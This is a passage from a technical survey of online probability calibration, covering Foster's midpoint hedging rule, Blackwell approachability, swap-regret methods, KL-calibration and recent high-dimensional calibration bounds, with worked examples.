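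Continuous calibration leads to Nash equilibria. Every player runs the same deterministic procedure, so they all have the same forecast c of everyone's behaviour. They respond with strategies β(c), which are nearly best replies to c and vary continuously with it. On days when the forecast is close to c, average play is close to β(c). Calibration requires this average to be close to c too, so c is nearly equal to β(c), and each player is nearly best-replying to what the others actually do. Foster and Hart prove that this happens on almost all days, and that each player needs to know only their own payoffs. The argument depends on leaky forecasts, because the players respond to the forecast when they choose their moves.

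Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, reverse this argument. They take a deterministic procedure for weak calibration, a variant that pools nearby forecasts, and feed it outcomes drawn from the smoothed best replies of a two-player game's players to its forecasts. After enough rounds, the forecast from a randomly chosen day yields an approximate Nash equilibrium with probability above one half. So if the procedure's total running time were polynomial in the number of outcomes and in the precision 1/ε, a randomised algorithm could efficiently find approximate Nash equilibria of two-player games. It could then efficiently solve every problem in the class PPAD, because each of them reduces to finding such equilibria. Most complexity theorists consider it unlikely that such an algorithm exists.

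| | Minimax route | Fixed-point route |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of calibration | Ordinary | Continuous |
| Forecast | Random | Deterministic |
| Daily calculation | Linear programme | Fixed point of a continuous function |
| Difficulty with many outcomes | Polynomial time | Probably not polynomial |
| If the forecast leaks | Guarantee fails | Guarantee holds |
| Repeated games | Average play approaches correlated equilibria | Play is close to Nash equilibria on almost all days |

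Foster and Hart also combine the two, using a fixed-point calculation to achieve ordinary calibration while randomising only among forecasts that lie very close together. When the only outcomes are rain and no rain, the extra difficulty disappears, because the minimax and fixed-point theorems both reduce to the fact that a continuous function cannot change sign without passing through zero.

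## Randomising between two neighbouring midpoints

For yes/no events, the forecaster can find her hedge without a linear programme. She looks for two neighbouring midpoints where the record shows too much rain for the lower forecast and too little for the higher one, then chooses between them at random. Foster published a rule of this kind in 1999. It is almost identical to the first procedure he and Vohra devised in 1991, whose proof was very long.

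### Foster's rule

Number the N intervals from left to right. Interval i runs from (i − 1)/N to i/N, and its midpoint is M(i) = (2i − 1)/(2N). For each midpoint the forecaster records n(i), the number of days on which she has announced it, and r(i), the number of those days that were wet. From these she calculates

excess(i) = r(i) − n(i) × i/N

deficit(i) = n(i) × (i − 1)/N − r(i)

The excess is positive if the frequency of rain lies above the interval, and the deficit is positive if it lies below. If neither is positive, the frequency is inside the interval. Foster divides both by T, the number of days so far, which leaves their signs and ratio unchanged.

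Each day the forecaster takes three steps:

1. If some midpoint has neither a positive excess nor a positive deficit, she announces it.
2. Otherwise she finds neighbours i − 1 and i such that excess(i − 1) and deficit(i) are both positive. She announces M(i − 1) with probability deficit(i)/(excess(i − 1) + deficit(i)), and M(i) with the remaining probability.
3. After seeing the weather, she adds the day to the record of the midpoint she announced.

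The second step always finds a pair. A frequency cannot be below 0 or above 1, so the first interval never has a deficit and the last never has an excess. If every frequency lies outside its interval, the first interval must have an excess and the last a deficit. The forecaster goes from left to right until it reaches an interval with a deficit, and the interval just before that one has an excess.

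Suppose N = 10, and the forecaster has said 0.65 on 40 days, of which 32 were wet, and 0.75 on 60 days, of which 36 were wet. The frequencies are 0.8 and 0.6, so it rained too often after the lower forecast and too rarely after the higher one. The excess at 0.65 is 32 − 28 = 4, and the deficit at 0.75 is 42 − 36 = 6. Foster divides these by T, giving 4/T and 6/T. Suppose also every midpoint below 0.65 has an excess and every midpoint above 0.75 has a deficit, so this is the only suitable pair. She then says 0.65 with probability 6/10 and 0.75 with probability 4/10.

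| Forecast | Probability | Amount outside the interval | Change if dry | Change if wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.6 | Excess of 4 | −0.7 | +0.3 |
| 0.75 | 0.4 | Deficit of 6 | +0.7 | −0.3 |

Multiplying the probability, the amount and the change in each row, then adding the rows, gives −1.68 + 1.68 = 0 for a dry day and 0.72 − 0.72 = 0 for a wet day. The hedge is exact because the two intervals share the border 0.7. Foster measures the excess of one and the deficit of the other from that border, so a dry or wet day changes them by equal and opposite amounts.

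Foster's paper gives the second step with M(i) and M(i + 1) instead of M(i − 1) and M(i), although its proof uses the correct pair. Carvajal (2009), in *Statistical calibration*, corrects what he takes to be a typo. He later corrected a typo in his own published version of the rule. In the example, Foster's printed rule would choose between 0.75 and 0.85, both of which already have too little rain, so a dry day would make either record worse. If the only deficit were in the tenth interval, the rule could even forecast 1.05.

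### Why the rule works: Blackwell's theorem

Foster used a theorem of David Blackwell to prove that the rule is calibrated. In *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs* (1956), Blackwell studied repeated games in which the payoff in each round is a list of numbers instead of a single number. Calibration fits this description because the forecaster has a separate error to control in every bin.

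The player wants her average payoff to end up in some target set. The set is *approachable* if she can make the distance between her average payoff and the set go to zero, whatever her opponent does. Blackwell's theorem applies to any target set that is convex and contains its own boundary:

*The set is approachable if and only if, for every mixed choice by the opponent, the player has a reply whose expected payoff lies in the set.*

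With payoffs of this kind, a player may have a good reply to each choice her opponent could make, yet have no choice that guarantees success in a single round. *Blackwell Approachability and Low-Regret Learning are Equivalent* (Abernethy, Bartlett and Hazan, 2010) gives an example. Two players choose numbers x and y between 0 and 1, the payoff is the pair (x, y), and the first player wants the numbers to be equal. She can match y if she knows it, but no x matches every y. If they play repeatedly, she can copy her opponent's previous choice, and after T rounds the averages of their numbers differ by at most 1/T.

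Blackwell's strategy turns each round into a game whose payoff is a single number. The player finds the point of the target set nearest to her average payoff so far, and draws a flat boundary through that point at right angles to the line joining the two. The whole target set lies on one side of this boundary. She then randomises so that her expected payoff lies on that side too, whatever the opponent does.

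Abernethy and colleagues show that such a choice always exists. Only the payoff's position relative to the boundary matters, and a single number describes it. For each opponent, the player has a reply that puts the expected payoff in the target set, and therefore on the correct side of the boundary. By the minimax theorem, she then has one mixed choice that works against every opponent.

In the forecasting game, the payoff is a list of 2N entries, a deficit and an excess for each interval. If the forecaster announces M(i) and the weather is a, the two entries for interval i are (i − 1)/N − a and a − i/N, and all the others are zero. The target is the set of lists with no positive entry. If she knows that the chance of rain lies in interval i, she can announce M(i), and no entry is positive on average. Hart used the same rounding reply but applied the minimax theorem once to the whole game,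 while Blackwell's strategy applies it every day to a small game that depends on the record.

It remains to check that Foster's probabilities are a suitable choice for the daily game. The nearest point of the target set has zeros in place of the positive entries and leaves the others unchanged. The line from this point to the average therefore involves only the positive excesses and deficits. Write w(i) for the probability of announcing M(i), and x⁺ for x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Blackwell's condition becomes

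Σ w(i) × [deficit(i)⁺ × ((i − 1)/N − a) + excess(i)⁺ × (a − i/N)] ≤ 0 for both a = 0 and a = 1

If the forecaster announces a midpoint with neither an excess nor a deficit, the sum is zero. If she mixes two neighbours with common border s = (i − 1)/N, the sum is

(a − s) × [w(i − 1) × excess(i − 1) − w(i) × deficit(i)]

Her probabilities make the bracket zero, so the condition holds whether or not it rains.

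The same calculation gives a bound for a finite number of days, which Foster did not work out. Let U be the sum of the squares of all the positive excesses and deficits. When the forecaster randomises between two neighbours, the expected increase in U is at most twice the expression above plus (a − s)². The expression is zero and (a − s)² is at most 1, so the expected increase is at most 1. When she announces a midpoint whose frequency is inside its interval, one day can create an excess or deficit of at most 1, so U again rises by at most 1. The expected value of U after T days is therefore at most T. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the expected sum of the positive excesses and deficits in the N bins is at most √(NT).

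The distance from a frequency to its midpoint is at most half an interval plus the distance by which the frequency lies outside the interval. Hence

E[K_T] ≤ 1/(2N) + √(N/T)

The second term is twice as large as in Hart's bound. For ten midpoints and 1,000 days, the bound is 0.15 instead of 0.10, and the forecaster needs 4,000 days to reach 0.10. In return, she can compute every forecast from two counts per midpoint, and the bound holds on every day of the game.

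### A simpler rule on the endpoint grid

Foster and Hart found a rule in 2021 that needs no excesses or deficits. The allowed forecasts are 0, 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1, and the forecaster uses only the error e(d), the frequency of rain in the bin minus the forecast. If some forecast has an error of zero, she announces it. Otherwise the error at 0 is positive and the error at 1 is negative, so somewhere along the list a positive error is followed by a negative one. She chooses between these two neighbours with probabilities that make the average error zero:

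probability of the lower forecast = |e(upper)| / (|e(lower)| + |e(upper)|)

For example, if the error is +0.05 at 0.6 and −0.15 at 0.7, she says 0.6 with probability 0.15/0.20 = 0.75 and 0.7 with probability 0.25. The average error is 0.75 × 0.05 − 0.25 × 0.15 = 0. On a graph of the errors, a straight line between the two points crosses zero at 0.625, which is also her average forecast.

This hedge is not exact, because today's error depends on which of the two forecasts she announces. Its precision is always half the distance between the two forecasts, or 1/(2N), as in the earlier example with midpoints 0.3 and 0.5. The general proof for forecast hedging then shows that the expected K_T cannot stay above 1/(2N) by any fixed amount as the game goes on. No procedure on this grid can guarantee a smaller long-run bound, because the chance of rain may lie halfway between two forecasts.

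Foster's rule has the same limit, but its proven guarantee is better for short games. For N = 10 and 1,000 days, the guarantee is 0.15, compared with about 0.30 for the simpler rule if one takes the square root of the bound on squared error in *Calibeating*. This difference may be due more to the proofs than to the rules.

Foster and Hart suggest that the ease of hedging yes/no forecasts may help explain why good calibration is so common in practice. For example, the website FiveThirtyEight reported in 2019 that it had made 107,962 forecasts of about 10%, and that 9% of those events had happened. Foster and Hart propose checking whether such forecasters' new errors tend to offset old ones, though they do not claim that the forecasters hedge deliberately.

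### What to check in running code

A midpoint that the forecaster has never used has no frequency of rain, so a program that divides by n(i) to compute one will fail. Foster treats the frequency as equal to the midpoint, so the forecaster can announce an unused midpoint without randomising in the first step of his rule. The formulas for excess and deficit need no special case, since both are zero when n(i) = 0. In the 2021 rule, the program must set the error of an unused forecast to zero. Nature can predict these early forecasts, but in Foster's rule each one can create an excess or deficit of at most one day.

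A frequency exactly on the border of its interval counts as inside. Rounding error can turn such a tie into a tiny excess or deficit. Working in whole numbers avoids this. Multiplied by N, the excess is N × r(i) − i × n(i) and the deficit is (i − 1) × n(i) − N × r(i). In the example these are 40 and 60, which give the same probabilities as 4 and 6. If several midpoints or pairs qualify, the forecaster may use any of them, as long as her choice does not depend on that day's weather.

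The program does not have to examine every midpoint in a long list. Abernethy and colleagues gave a calibrated procedure whose running time grows only as log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted error. Foster's rule allows a similar speedup. The program checks the first and last midpoints, then repeatedly checks the middle of the remaining range and keeps the half that starts with an excess and ends with a deficit. If it finds a midpoint whose frequency lies inside that midpoint's interval, it stops and announces that midpoint. For 1,000 midpoints this takes about a dozen checks.

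The forecaster must announce one of the two midpoints, drawn at random. Two simpler options are to announce their weighted average, which is 0.69 in the example, or to round that average to the nearest midpoint, 0.65. Mannor and Stoltz (2010) warn in *A Geometric Proof of Calibration* that either shortcut makes the rule deterministic, so it can no longer guarantee calibration.

As with any randomised procedure, the draw must stay secret until Nature has chosen the weather. A random-number generator gives no protection if Nature knows its seed, the number from which it computes all its draws. Foster points out that the randomisation hides only the last digit of the forecast, because the two possible forecasts are neighbours.

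### Announcing both midpoints

A forecaster who cannot keep the draw secret can announce both midpoints as a range, if her audience accepts a different scoring rule. Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, count a dry day under the lower midpoint and a wet day under the upper one. In the example, she says "between 0.65 and 0.75". A dry day then reduces the excess at 0.65 from 4 to 3.3, and a wet day reduces the deficit at 0.75 from 6 to 5.7. Either outcome improves the record, even if Nature chooses the weather after hearing the forecast.

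If the forecaster uses ranges from the start, no excess or deficit ever exceeds 1, so K_T under this scoring is at most 1/(2N) + N/T. For ten midpoints and 1,000 days, this bound is 0.06, and it holds for every record, not just on average. Gupta and Ramdas prove that with ordinary forecasts on a fixed grid of midpoints, no procedure can make the part of the error above 1/(2N) shrink faster than 1/√T against every opponent.

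The scoring is generous, so the width of the range must be limited. Otherwise a forecaster could say "between 0 and 1" every day and never be wrong. Gupta and Ramdas argue that a narrow range is almost as useful to a listener as a single number. That is plausible for a traveller deciding whether to take an umbrella, unless her threshold for taking one falls inside the range.

### More than two outcomes

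If the weather can be wet, dry or snowy, the errors no longer lie along a line, so the forecaster cannot look for a change of sign. Mannor and Stoltz use Blackwell's theorem to prove calibration for any finite number A of outcomes in about ten lines. A forecast is now a list of A probabilities, and the forecaster chooses a finite grid of these lists such that every possible list is within ε of a grid point. Each grid point has its own block in the payoff. On the days she announces that point, the block receives the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is written as a list with a 1 for what happened and zeros elsewhere. The target is the set of payoffs whose block sizes add up to at most ε.

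Suppose Nature draws the outcome from a known list of probabilities q. The forecaster can satisfy Blackwell's condition by announcing a grid point within ε of q. Only one block of the expected payoff is then nonzero, and its size is at most ε, so the expected payoff lies in the target. This is the rounding reply with grid points in place of midpoints.

The proof is short, but the method requires more computation than Foster's rule. Each day the forecaster finds the point in the target nearest to her average payoff, then solves a linear programme for her probabilities. An approximate solution takes time of order ε^(−(A+1)), ignoring logarithms and constants. With two outcomes that is 1/ε³, whereas Foster's rule takes about 1/ε even if it examines every midpoint.

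The number of days needed also rises quickly with A, the number of outcomes. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the forecaster can choose only A − 1 of them freely and needs about N = ε^(−(A−1)) grid points. As with midpoints, the error is about ε from rounding plus √(N/T). These two terms are equal when ε is about T^(−1/(A+1)). Mannor and Stoltz achieve this rate with probability one, up to a factor of √(ln T), by restarting with finer grids in blocks of 2, 4, 8 and more days. For two outcomes, the rate is Hart's T^(−1/3). Leaving constants aside, an error of 0.1 takes about 1,000 days with two outcomes, 10,000 with three and 10^11 with ten.

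For years, the number of days every known procedure needed grew exponentially with the number of outcomes, and some researchers conjectured that this was unavoidable. Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, showed that it can be avoided if the permitted error stays fixed. Fishelson and Mohri (2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, reduced the number of days further, to A^(O(1/ε)), where O(1/ε) means at most a constant times 1/ε. With the permitted error fixed, doubling the number of outcomes roughly squares the number of days a grid procedure needs, but multiplies the number theirs needs by only a constant.

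Fishelson and Mohri's forecaster uses no grid. Each day she stores an average of all past outcomes, in which the latest has weight 1, the one before it 1/3, the next 1/5 and so on. She then draws her forecast from the stored averages, giving recent ones more weight in the same way. The same procedure works for several yes/no events at once, such as rain in each of many cities, for which no earlier method avoided the exponential dependence. For a single yes/no event, the midpoint rules remain much faster when the permitted error is small, because they need about 1/ε³ days, while Fishelson and Mohri's bound grows exponentially in 1/ε.

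## Squared calibration error as swap regret

Foster's rule and the hedging procedures control the gap in each bin directly. Fishelson and colleagues reached the same T^(1/3) rate for cumulative squared error by treating the error as a form of regret. Regret is the usual measure of performance in online learning, the branch of computer science that studies repeated decisions.

### The best substitute for a forecast

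Suppose a forecaster looks back over her record and may relabel her bins. Wherever she said 0.3 she can substitute some other number, as long as she uses the same substitute every time. Her *swap regret* is the total loss she would have saved with the best substitutes. Take squared loss, (a − d)², and let s be the substitute for d. Over the days in the bin, the saving is

Σ (a_t − d)² − Σ (a_t − s)² = n(d) × [(ā(d) − d)² − (ā(d) − s)²]

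Both sums on the left contain the spread of the outcomes around the bin's frequency of rain, so it cancels. The saving is largest when s equals ā(d), and it is then n(d) × (ā(d) − d)², or G(d)²/n(d). Adding up the bins gives

swap regret of squared loss = T × Q_T

In the 20-day record from the beginning of the report, using the labels 0.4 and 0.6 instead would have reduced the forecaster's squared loss by an average of 0.01 a day. The total reduction over the 20 days is 0.2, which equals her cumulative squared calibration error.

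Peng traces this approach to Foster and Vohra's 1998 paper, which obtained calibration by keeping the swap regret of the Brier score small.

### Why absolute error does not fit

Squared loss has the advantage of adding up day by day. Each day's loss depends only on that day's forecast and weather, so an algorithm can compute it at the end of the day. A day's contribution to K_T also depends on the earlier days in the same bin.

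Absolute calibration error is not the swap regret of any other loss either, as Fishelson and colleagues point out. In a bin with forecast d where it rained on a share f of the days, the forecaster's average loss is a straight line in f, whatever the loss function. The average loss of the best substitute forecast, H(f), does not depend on d. If the difference between the two were |f − d| for every d, then H(f) would be a straight line minus |f − d|, with its only kink at f = d. But no function can have its only kink at 0.3 and also its only kink at 0.7. For squared error, H(f) = f(1 − f) works for every d.

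The loss |a − d| is unsuitable because it can favor miscalibrated forecasts over calibrated ones. If it rains on four days out of ten and the forecaster says 0.4 each day, she is perfectly calibrated and her total loss is 4.8. Saying 0 every day would have reduced it to 4.

### One learner for each forecast

*External regret* is easier to control than swap regret. It compares the forecaster's loss with that of the best single number, used every day. In 2007 Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to build an algorithm with small swap regret out of several algorithms with small external regret. Fishelson and colleagues adapt their method to forecasts:

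1. The forecaster assigns a learner, an algorithm with small external regret, to each forecast on her grid.
2. Each morning every learner recommends a number between 0 and 1. She converts it into probabilities for the two nearest grid forecasts on either side, chosen so that their average equals the recommendation.
3. She arranges these probabilities in a table with one row per learner, and finds a *stationary distribution*. This is a set of probabilities that stays the same if she draws a forecast from it and then redraws using that forecast's row.
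4. She draws the day's forecast from the stationary distribution.
5. After seeing the weather, she charges each learner the squared loss of its recommendation, multiplied by the probability she gave to that learner's forecast.

With the two midpoints 1/4 and 3/4, the table might look like this:

| Learner for | Recommendation | Probability of 1/4 | Probability of 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
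| 3/4 | 0.65 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The stationary distribution puts probability 0.4 on 1/4 and 0.6 on 3/4, since 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4.

The forecast has the same distribution whether the forecaster draws it directly or first draws a learner and then follows its rounded recommendation. So, apart from rounding, her expected loss equals the total loss she assigns to the learners. If she had replaced 1/4 by a fixed number s throughout the game, her expected loss from those forecasts would have been exactly what she would have assigned to the first learner for recommending s every day. The best substitute for 1/4 would therefore have reduced her loss by at most that learner's external regret, and the same holds for every other forecast and its learner. Her swap regret is at most the sum of the learners' external regrets plus the extra loss from rounding.

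### Reaching T^(1/3)

Both parts of this bound are small because squared loss is curved. Fishelson and colleagues update each learner by gradient descent, which moves its recommendation a little towards the latest outcome. For squared loss, their step size makes the recommendation essentially a running average. The learner for 0.3 soon recommends the average frequency of rain, with each day weighted by the probability the forecaster gave to saying 0.3. If these probabilities sum to W, the learner's external regret is at most 1 + ln(1 + W).

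If neighbouring forecasts are 1/N apart, rounding at random between them adds at most 1/(4N²) to a day's expected squared loss. Rounding every recommendation to the nearest grid forecast could add an amount of order 1/N, because the error would not average out. On the grid 0, 1/N, ..., 1, the total is

swap regret ≤ T/(4N²) + (N + 1)(1 + ln(1 + T/(N + 1)))

With N close to T^(1/3), both terms are of order T^(1/3), up to a logarithmic factor. The average squared error is at most 0.063 for N = 10 over 1,000 days, and at most 0.0011 for N = 100 over a million days.

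A general-purpose learner would do worse because it treats the grid forecasts as unrelated options and cannot use the fact that 0.31 is nearly as good as 0.32. The standard bound for such a learner is of order √(NT), and balancing this against the rounding error gives a bound of order T^(3/5).

The method also works for a forecaster restricted to multiples of ε, such as a newspaper that prints forecasts in multiples of 5%. Fishelson and colleagues allow only substitutes that are also multiples of ε, since otherwise the regret would include rounding error that the forecaster cannot avoid. They replace the squared loss with straight lines between these multiples, so that random rounding adds nothing to the expected loss, and obtain a cumulative error of order √(εT) or T^(1/3), whichever is larger. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this is about 220 for multiples of 5% and a million days, compared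 with about 2,600 for rounding the output of the unrestricted procedure and about 4,500 for treating the 21 forecasts as unrelated options.

Swap regret of order √T was known to be achievable for linear losses, and T^(1/3) for smooth, strongly convex ones. For convex losses in general, which include both, the best known rate was T^(2/3), and it was unclear whether this larger rate was necessary. Hu, Schneider and Wu (2026), in *Near-optimal Swap Regret Minimization for Convex Losses*, reduced the rate to √T × log T for every convex loss of bounded slope, first by a minimax argument and then with an efficient algorithm.

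No single grid works. If the forecaster knows the loss will be |v − d|, she needs about √T grid points to land close enough to v. But if two distant forecasts are almost equally good, chance may favour the wrong one in every bin, and the regret grows with the number of bins. Hu and colleagues therefore use grids of several finenesses at once, choosing a fine one when the possible outcomes lie close together and a coarse one when they are spread out. Their method also applies to calibration for medians, whose error is the swap regret of |a − d|. A fair coin forces an error of order √T for medians, so their rate is optimal up to the logarithm.

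### Announced probabilities and drawn forecasts

Fishelson and colleagues bound a version of Q_T that is computed from the probabilities the forecaster assigns to each forecast, instead of from the forecasts she draws, as in the earlier definition. If she gives the forecast 0.3 a probability of 0.4 today, then 0.4 of a day goes into the bin of 0.3, whichever forecast she draws. If x_t(d) is the probability of forecast d on day t, the bin of d has size Σ x_t(d), and its frequency of rain is Σ x_t(d) a_t divided by that size. Computer scientists call this version pseudo-calibration or distributional calibration.

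The error of the announced probabilities can differ from the error of the forecasts actually drawn. Suppose wet and dry days alternate. Before each wet day, the forecaster says 0.75 with probability 3/4 and 0.25 with probability 1/4. Before each dry day, she swaps these probabilities. The weighted frequency of rain is then 0.75 in the 0.75 bin and 0.25 in the 0.25 bin, so the announced probabilities have zero error. But after 1,000 days of drawn forecasts, the number of wet days in each bin typically differs by chance from the sum of the forecasts there by about six, so the cumulative absolute error is about 12, and it grows like √T.

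The cumulative squared error of the drawn forecasts, however, is only about 0.23 no matter how long the game lasts. The squared gap grows in proportion to the number of days in the bin, and dividing by that number leaves a constant. Drawing the forecasts therefore adds a roughly constant amount of squared error per bin.

A bound on the announced probabilities is convenient because it holds with certainty for every sequence of weather. But it is weaker than a bound on the drawn forecasts, because a substitute for the announced forecasts must do well on average over the draws, while a substitute for the drawn forecasts can be chosen to fit the draws that occurred. A traveller who hears only the drawn forecast, such as "30%", needs the stronger guarantee.

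### Measuring error by Kullback–Leibler divergence

*Simultaneous Swap Regret Minimization via KL-Calibration*, by Luo, Senapati and Sharan, extends the T^(1/3) rate to forecasts drawn at random and to a stricter measure of error. It replaces squared loss with log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. A forecast of 0.8 for rain has a log loss of 0.22 if it rains and 1.61 if it does not.

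The best substitute is again the frequency of rain in the bin. If that frequency is q, announcing p costs on average

KL(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

more than announcing q. This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The swap regret of log loss is therefore Σ n(d) × KL(ā(d), d), which the paper calls the KL-calibration error. By Pinsker's inequality the divergence is never smaller than (q − p)², so any upper bound on this error also bounds T × Q_T.

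The two measures disagree most near 0 and 1:

| Forecast p | Frequency q | Squared distance | KL(q, p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.0016 | 0.0032 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.0016 | 0.0413 |

An insurer who hears 1% when the truth is 5% would probably agree with the last column.

A small KL-calibration error limits the swap regret of many other losses at the same time. For each bounded proper scoring rule, Luo, Senapati and Sharan consider the average loss of a forecaster who announces the true probability p, as a function of p. If this function has a continuous second derivative between 0 and 1, the rule's swap regret is at most a constant times the KL-calibration error. If the second derivative is at most G in absolute value, the swap regret is at most G times the cumulative squared error. Neither bound applies to the traveller who takes an umbrella above a fixed threshold, because her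 average loss has a kink at the threshold. For such rules, the paper's bound on swap regret is of order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

### The minimax proof with an uneven grid

Luo, Senapati and Sharan follow Hart's plan to show that a forecaster can achieve a small KL-calibration error. The size of the rounding error changes, because KL(q, p) can be nearly as large as (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)). On an even grid with spacing 1/K, the forecast 1/K can add a rounding error of about 1/K a day, while the T^(1/3) rate requires a daily rounding error of order 1/K².

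They therefore use the forecasts

sin²(πi/(2K)) for i = 1, ..., K − 1

For K = 10, these grid points are about 0.024, 0.095, 0.206, 0.345, 0.5 and one minus each of these values. The spacing near a forecast p is about (π/K) × √(p(1 − p)), so the squared spacing divided by p(1 − p) is about π²/K² everywhere on the grid.

The noise also needs a bound that shrinks with p(1 − p), because dividing the earlier variance bound of 1/4 by a tiny p(1 − p) would give too large a result. Freedman's inequality shows that, with high probability, the noise in a well-filled bin is at most about √(n(d) × p(1 − p)) times a logarithmic factor, so the small denominator cancels. Bins with too few days for this bound need a separate estimate, which adds some logarithmic factors.

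Rounding then contributes T/K² and noise contributes K × (log T)^(5/2). The choice K = T^(1/3)/(log T)^(5/6) balances them and gives an expected KL-calibration error of order T^(1/3) × (log T)^(5/3).

### An algorithm for log loss

The minimax proof again supplies no practical procedure, so Luo, Senapati and Sharan also apply the Blum–Mansour method to log loss. Each learner averages all numbers between 0 and 1, giving more weight to those that would have done well so far. For log loss the average has a simple form. If the learner's forecast has had total probability W on wet days and D on dry ones, the learner recommends

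(W + 1)/(W + D + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a probability from a record, except that days can count fractionally. Its external regret is at most ln(T + 1).

Rounding causes more trouble, because log loss is very steep near 0. Near that end of the grid, one forecast z has a neighbour close to 4z. Suppose a learner recommends 2.5z, halfway between them. Rounding down to z raises the loss on a wet day by ln 2.5, or about 0.92. Choosing between the two with a fair coin raises it by about 0.22 on average. Neither increase shrinks as the grid gets finer.

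The paper's solution is to favour the forecast closer to one half. If the neighbours are u below and v above the recommendation w, the probabilities are in the ratio

lower : upper = (v − w)/(v(1 − v)) : (w − u)/(u(1 − u))

In the example, this gives z a probability of about 0.2 and 4z about 0.8. Compared with no rounding, the expected log loss is then about 0.19 lower on a wet day and about 0.9z higher on a dry day, and this increase is only of order 1/K². Over the whole game, the KL-calibration error of the announced probabilities is of order T^(1/3) × (log T)^(2/3). For drawn forecasts, Luo, Senapati and Sharan give only the existence proof and leave open an explicit high-probability guarantee for log loss.

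### A high-probability bound for squared error

For squared error they can pass from announced probabilities to drawn forecasts. Whatever procedure the forecaster uses, if she has m forecasts on her grid, then with probability at least 1 − δ

cumulative squared error of drawn forecasts ≤ 6 × (error of announced probabilities) + 96m × ln(4m/δ)

In the last term, each bin contributes a roughly constant amount, and the logarithm allows for bad luck in any of the bins. With about T^(1/3) forecasts, the bound is again of order T^(1/3), up to logarithms. The procedure of Fishelson and colleagues also qualifies and takes less computation than the one for log loss.

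Luo, Senapati and Sharan describe this as the first bound below √T for the squared error of drawn forecasts. That is fair for bounds that hold with high probability, but Foster and Hart's 2021 hedging proof already implied a bound of order T^(1/3) × log T on the expected error.

The older route also gives a stronger bound for ordinary purposes. With 101 forecasts, a million days and a failure probability of 5%, the new inequality, combined with the bound on announced probabilities above, limits Q_T to about 0.094. The daily minimax procedure has an expected Q_T of at most 0.00028, so by Markov's inequality Q_T stays below 0.0056 with probability at least 95%. Halving the allowed failure probability doubles Markov's bound but barely changes the new one. At this horizon, the new inequality gives the better bound only when the allowed failure probability is about 0.2% or less.

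### Many outcomes

Swap regret has been most useful for forecasting things with many possible outcomes, such as the next word of a text. Peng avoided the exponential dependence on the number of outcomes, A, by replacing the grid with averages of past outcomes.

The forecaster runs several simple forecasters side by side. The first announces the frequencies of the outcomes since the game began, updating them from time to time. The second divides the game into H equal stretches and starts over in each. The third divides each of those stretches into H equal parts, and so on for L levels. Each day the forecaster picks a level at random and announces its current frequencies.

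Past frequencies may be poor forecasts, for instance if a dry season follows a snowy one. But then each season is more uniform than the year as a whole, so the next level down forecasts better. Peng measures uniformity by entropy, which is 0 if one outcome always occurs and ln A if all are equally common. Whenever a level forecasts badly, the average entropy of the parts is well below that of the whole. Entropy can fall by at most ln A in total, so the average fall per level is at most (ln A)/L, and the average error is about √((ln A)/L). An error of ε requires about (ln A)/ε² levels. With H = 1/ε⁴, the game lasts H^L days, which is A raised to a power of order (1/ε²) × log(1/ε).

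To get an absolute error of ε from squared loss, the forecaster would need an average swap regret of about ε²/A, whereas ε²/ln A is enough with log loss.

Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues (2026) show in *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret* that TreeCal, a nearly identical procedure from 2025, is a special case of a known algorithm for swap regret. Their proof covers forecasts from any bounded convex set and any distance measure, and the forecaster does not need to know which measure her audience will use. For squared distance, the exponent is of order 1/ε instead of 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors.

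Fishelson and Mohri improved the rates again in October 2026 with their harmonic weights. The table shows how many days are enough for an average error of ε.

| Forecast | Grid procedures | Averages of past outcomes, 2025 | Harmonic weights, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One event with A outcomes | (1/ε)^(O(A)) | A^(O(log(1/ε)/ε²)) | A^(O(1/ε)) |
| A separate yes/no events | (1/ε)^(O(A)) | Still exponential in A | A^(O(1/ε)) |
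| A point in a ball in A dimensions | (1/ε)^(O(A)) | exp(O(log(1/ε)/ε²)) | exp(O(1/ε)) |

In the last row, the number of days the newer methods need does not depend on the dimension. The 2026 bounds hold on every record for announced probabilities and on average for drawn forecasts.

These rates are better only when the number of outcomes A is large. For ten outcomes and an error of 0.1, ignoring constants, the formula for Peng's procedure gives about 10^921 days, compared with 10^11 for a grid procedure. At the same error, Peng's figure falls below the grid's only at around 3,200 outcomes.

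Some exponential dependence on the error is unavoidable. Peng proved that the number of days must be at least A raised to a power of order log(1/ε). Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues strengthened this by running the connection with swap regret in the other direction. A player who replies optimally to calibrated forecasts has small swap regret, and there are games in which any player needs exponentially many rounds to achieve that. It follows that no forecaster can guarantee an error of ε within

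exp(c × min(A^(1/14), ε^(−1/6)))

days, for some constant c > 0. When A is large, the exponent must therefore grow at least like ε^(−1/6), while the best procedure has an exponent proportional to 1/ε.

A forecaster can avoid needing exponentially many days if she serves only listeners with few choices. In *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret*, Rivkin, Deo-Campo Vuong and colleagues (2026) consider listeners who each choose among at most k actions and reply optimally to the forecast. If the forecaster knows k and forecasts A yes/no events, she can keep every listener's swap regret to order A × √(kT log T), although the computation is very long. For two events, an efficient algorithm achieves order √(kT log T) without knowing k. Rivkin and colleagues also explain why k is hard to remove from the bound. If a bound did not depend on k, and its exponent of T stayed below 1 by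 the same margin in every dimension, it would imply far faster calibration than any known procedure achieves.

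## Replies that do better than rounding

The minimax step works for any reply, so a better reply than rounding improves the forecaster's guarantee without changing the rest of the proof.

For absolute error, rounding gives a cumulative error of order T^(2/3). Nobody improved on this rate for a quarter of a century after Foster and Vohra's 1998 paper, until Yuval Dagan and five co-authors did in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024). Their forecaster knows p_t, the chance of rain, but sometimes announces a nearby, less accurate value to cancel an earlier gap.

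### What rounding gives away

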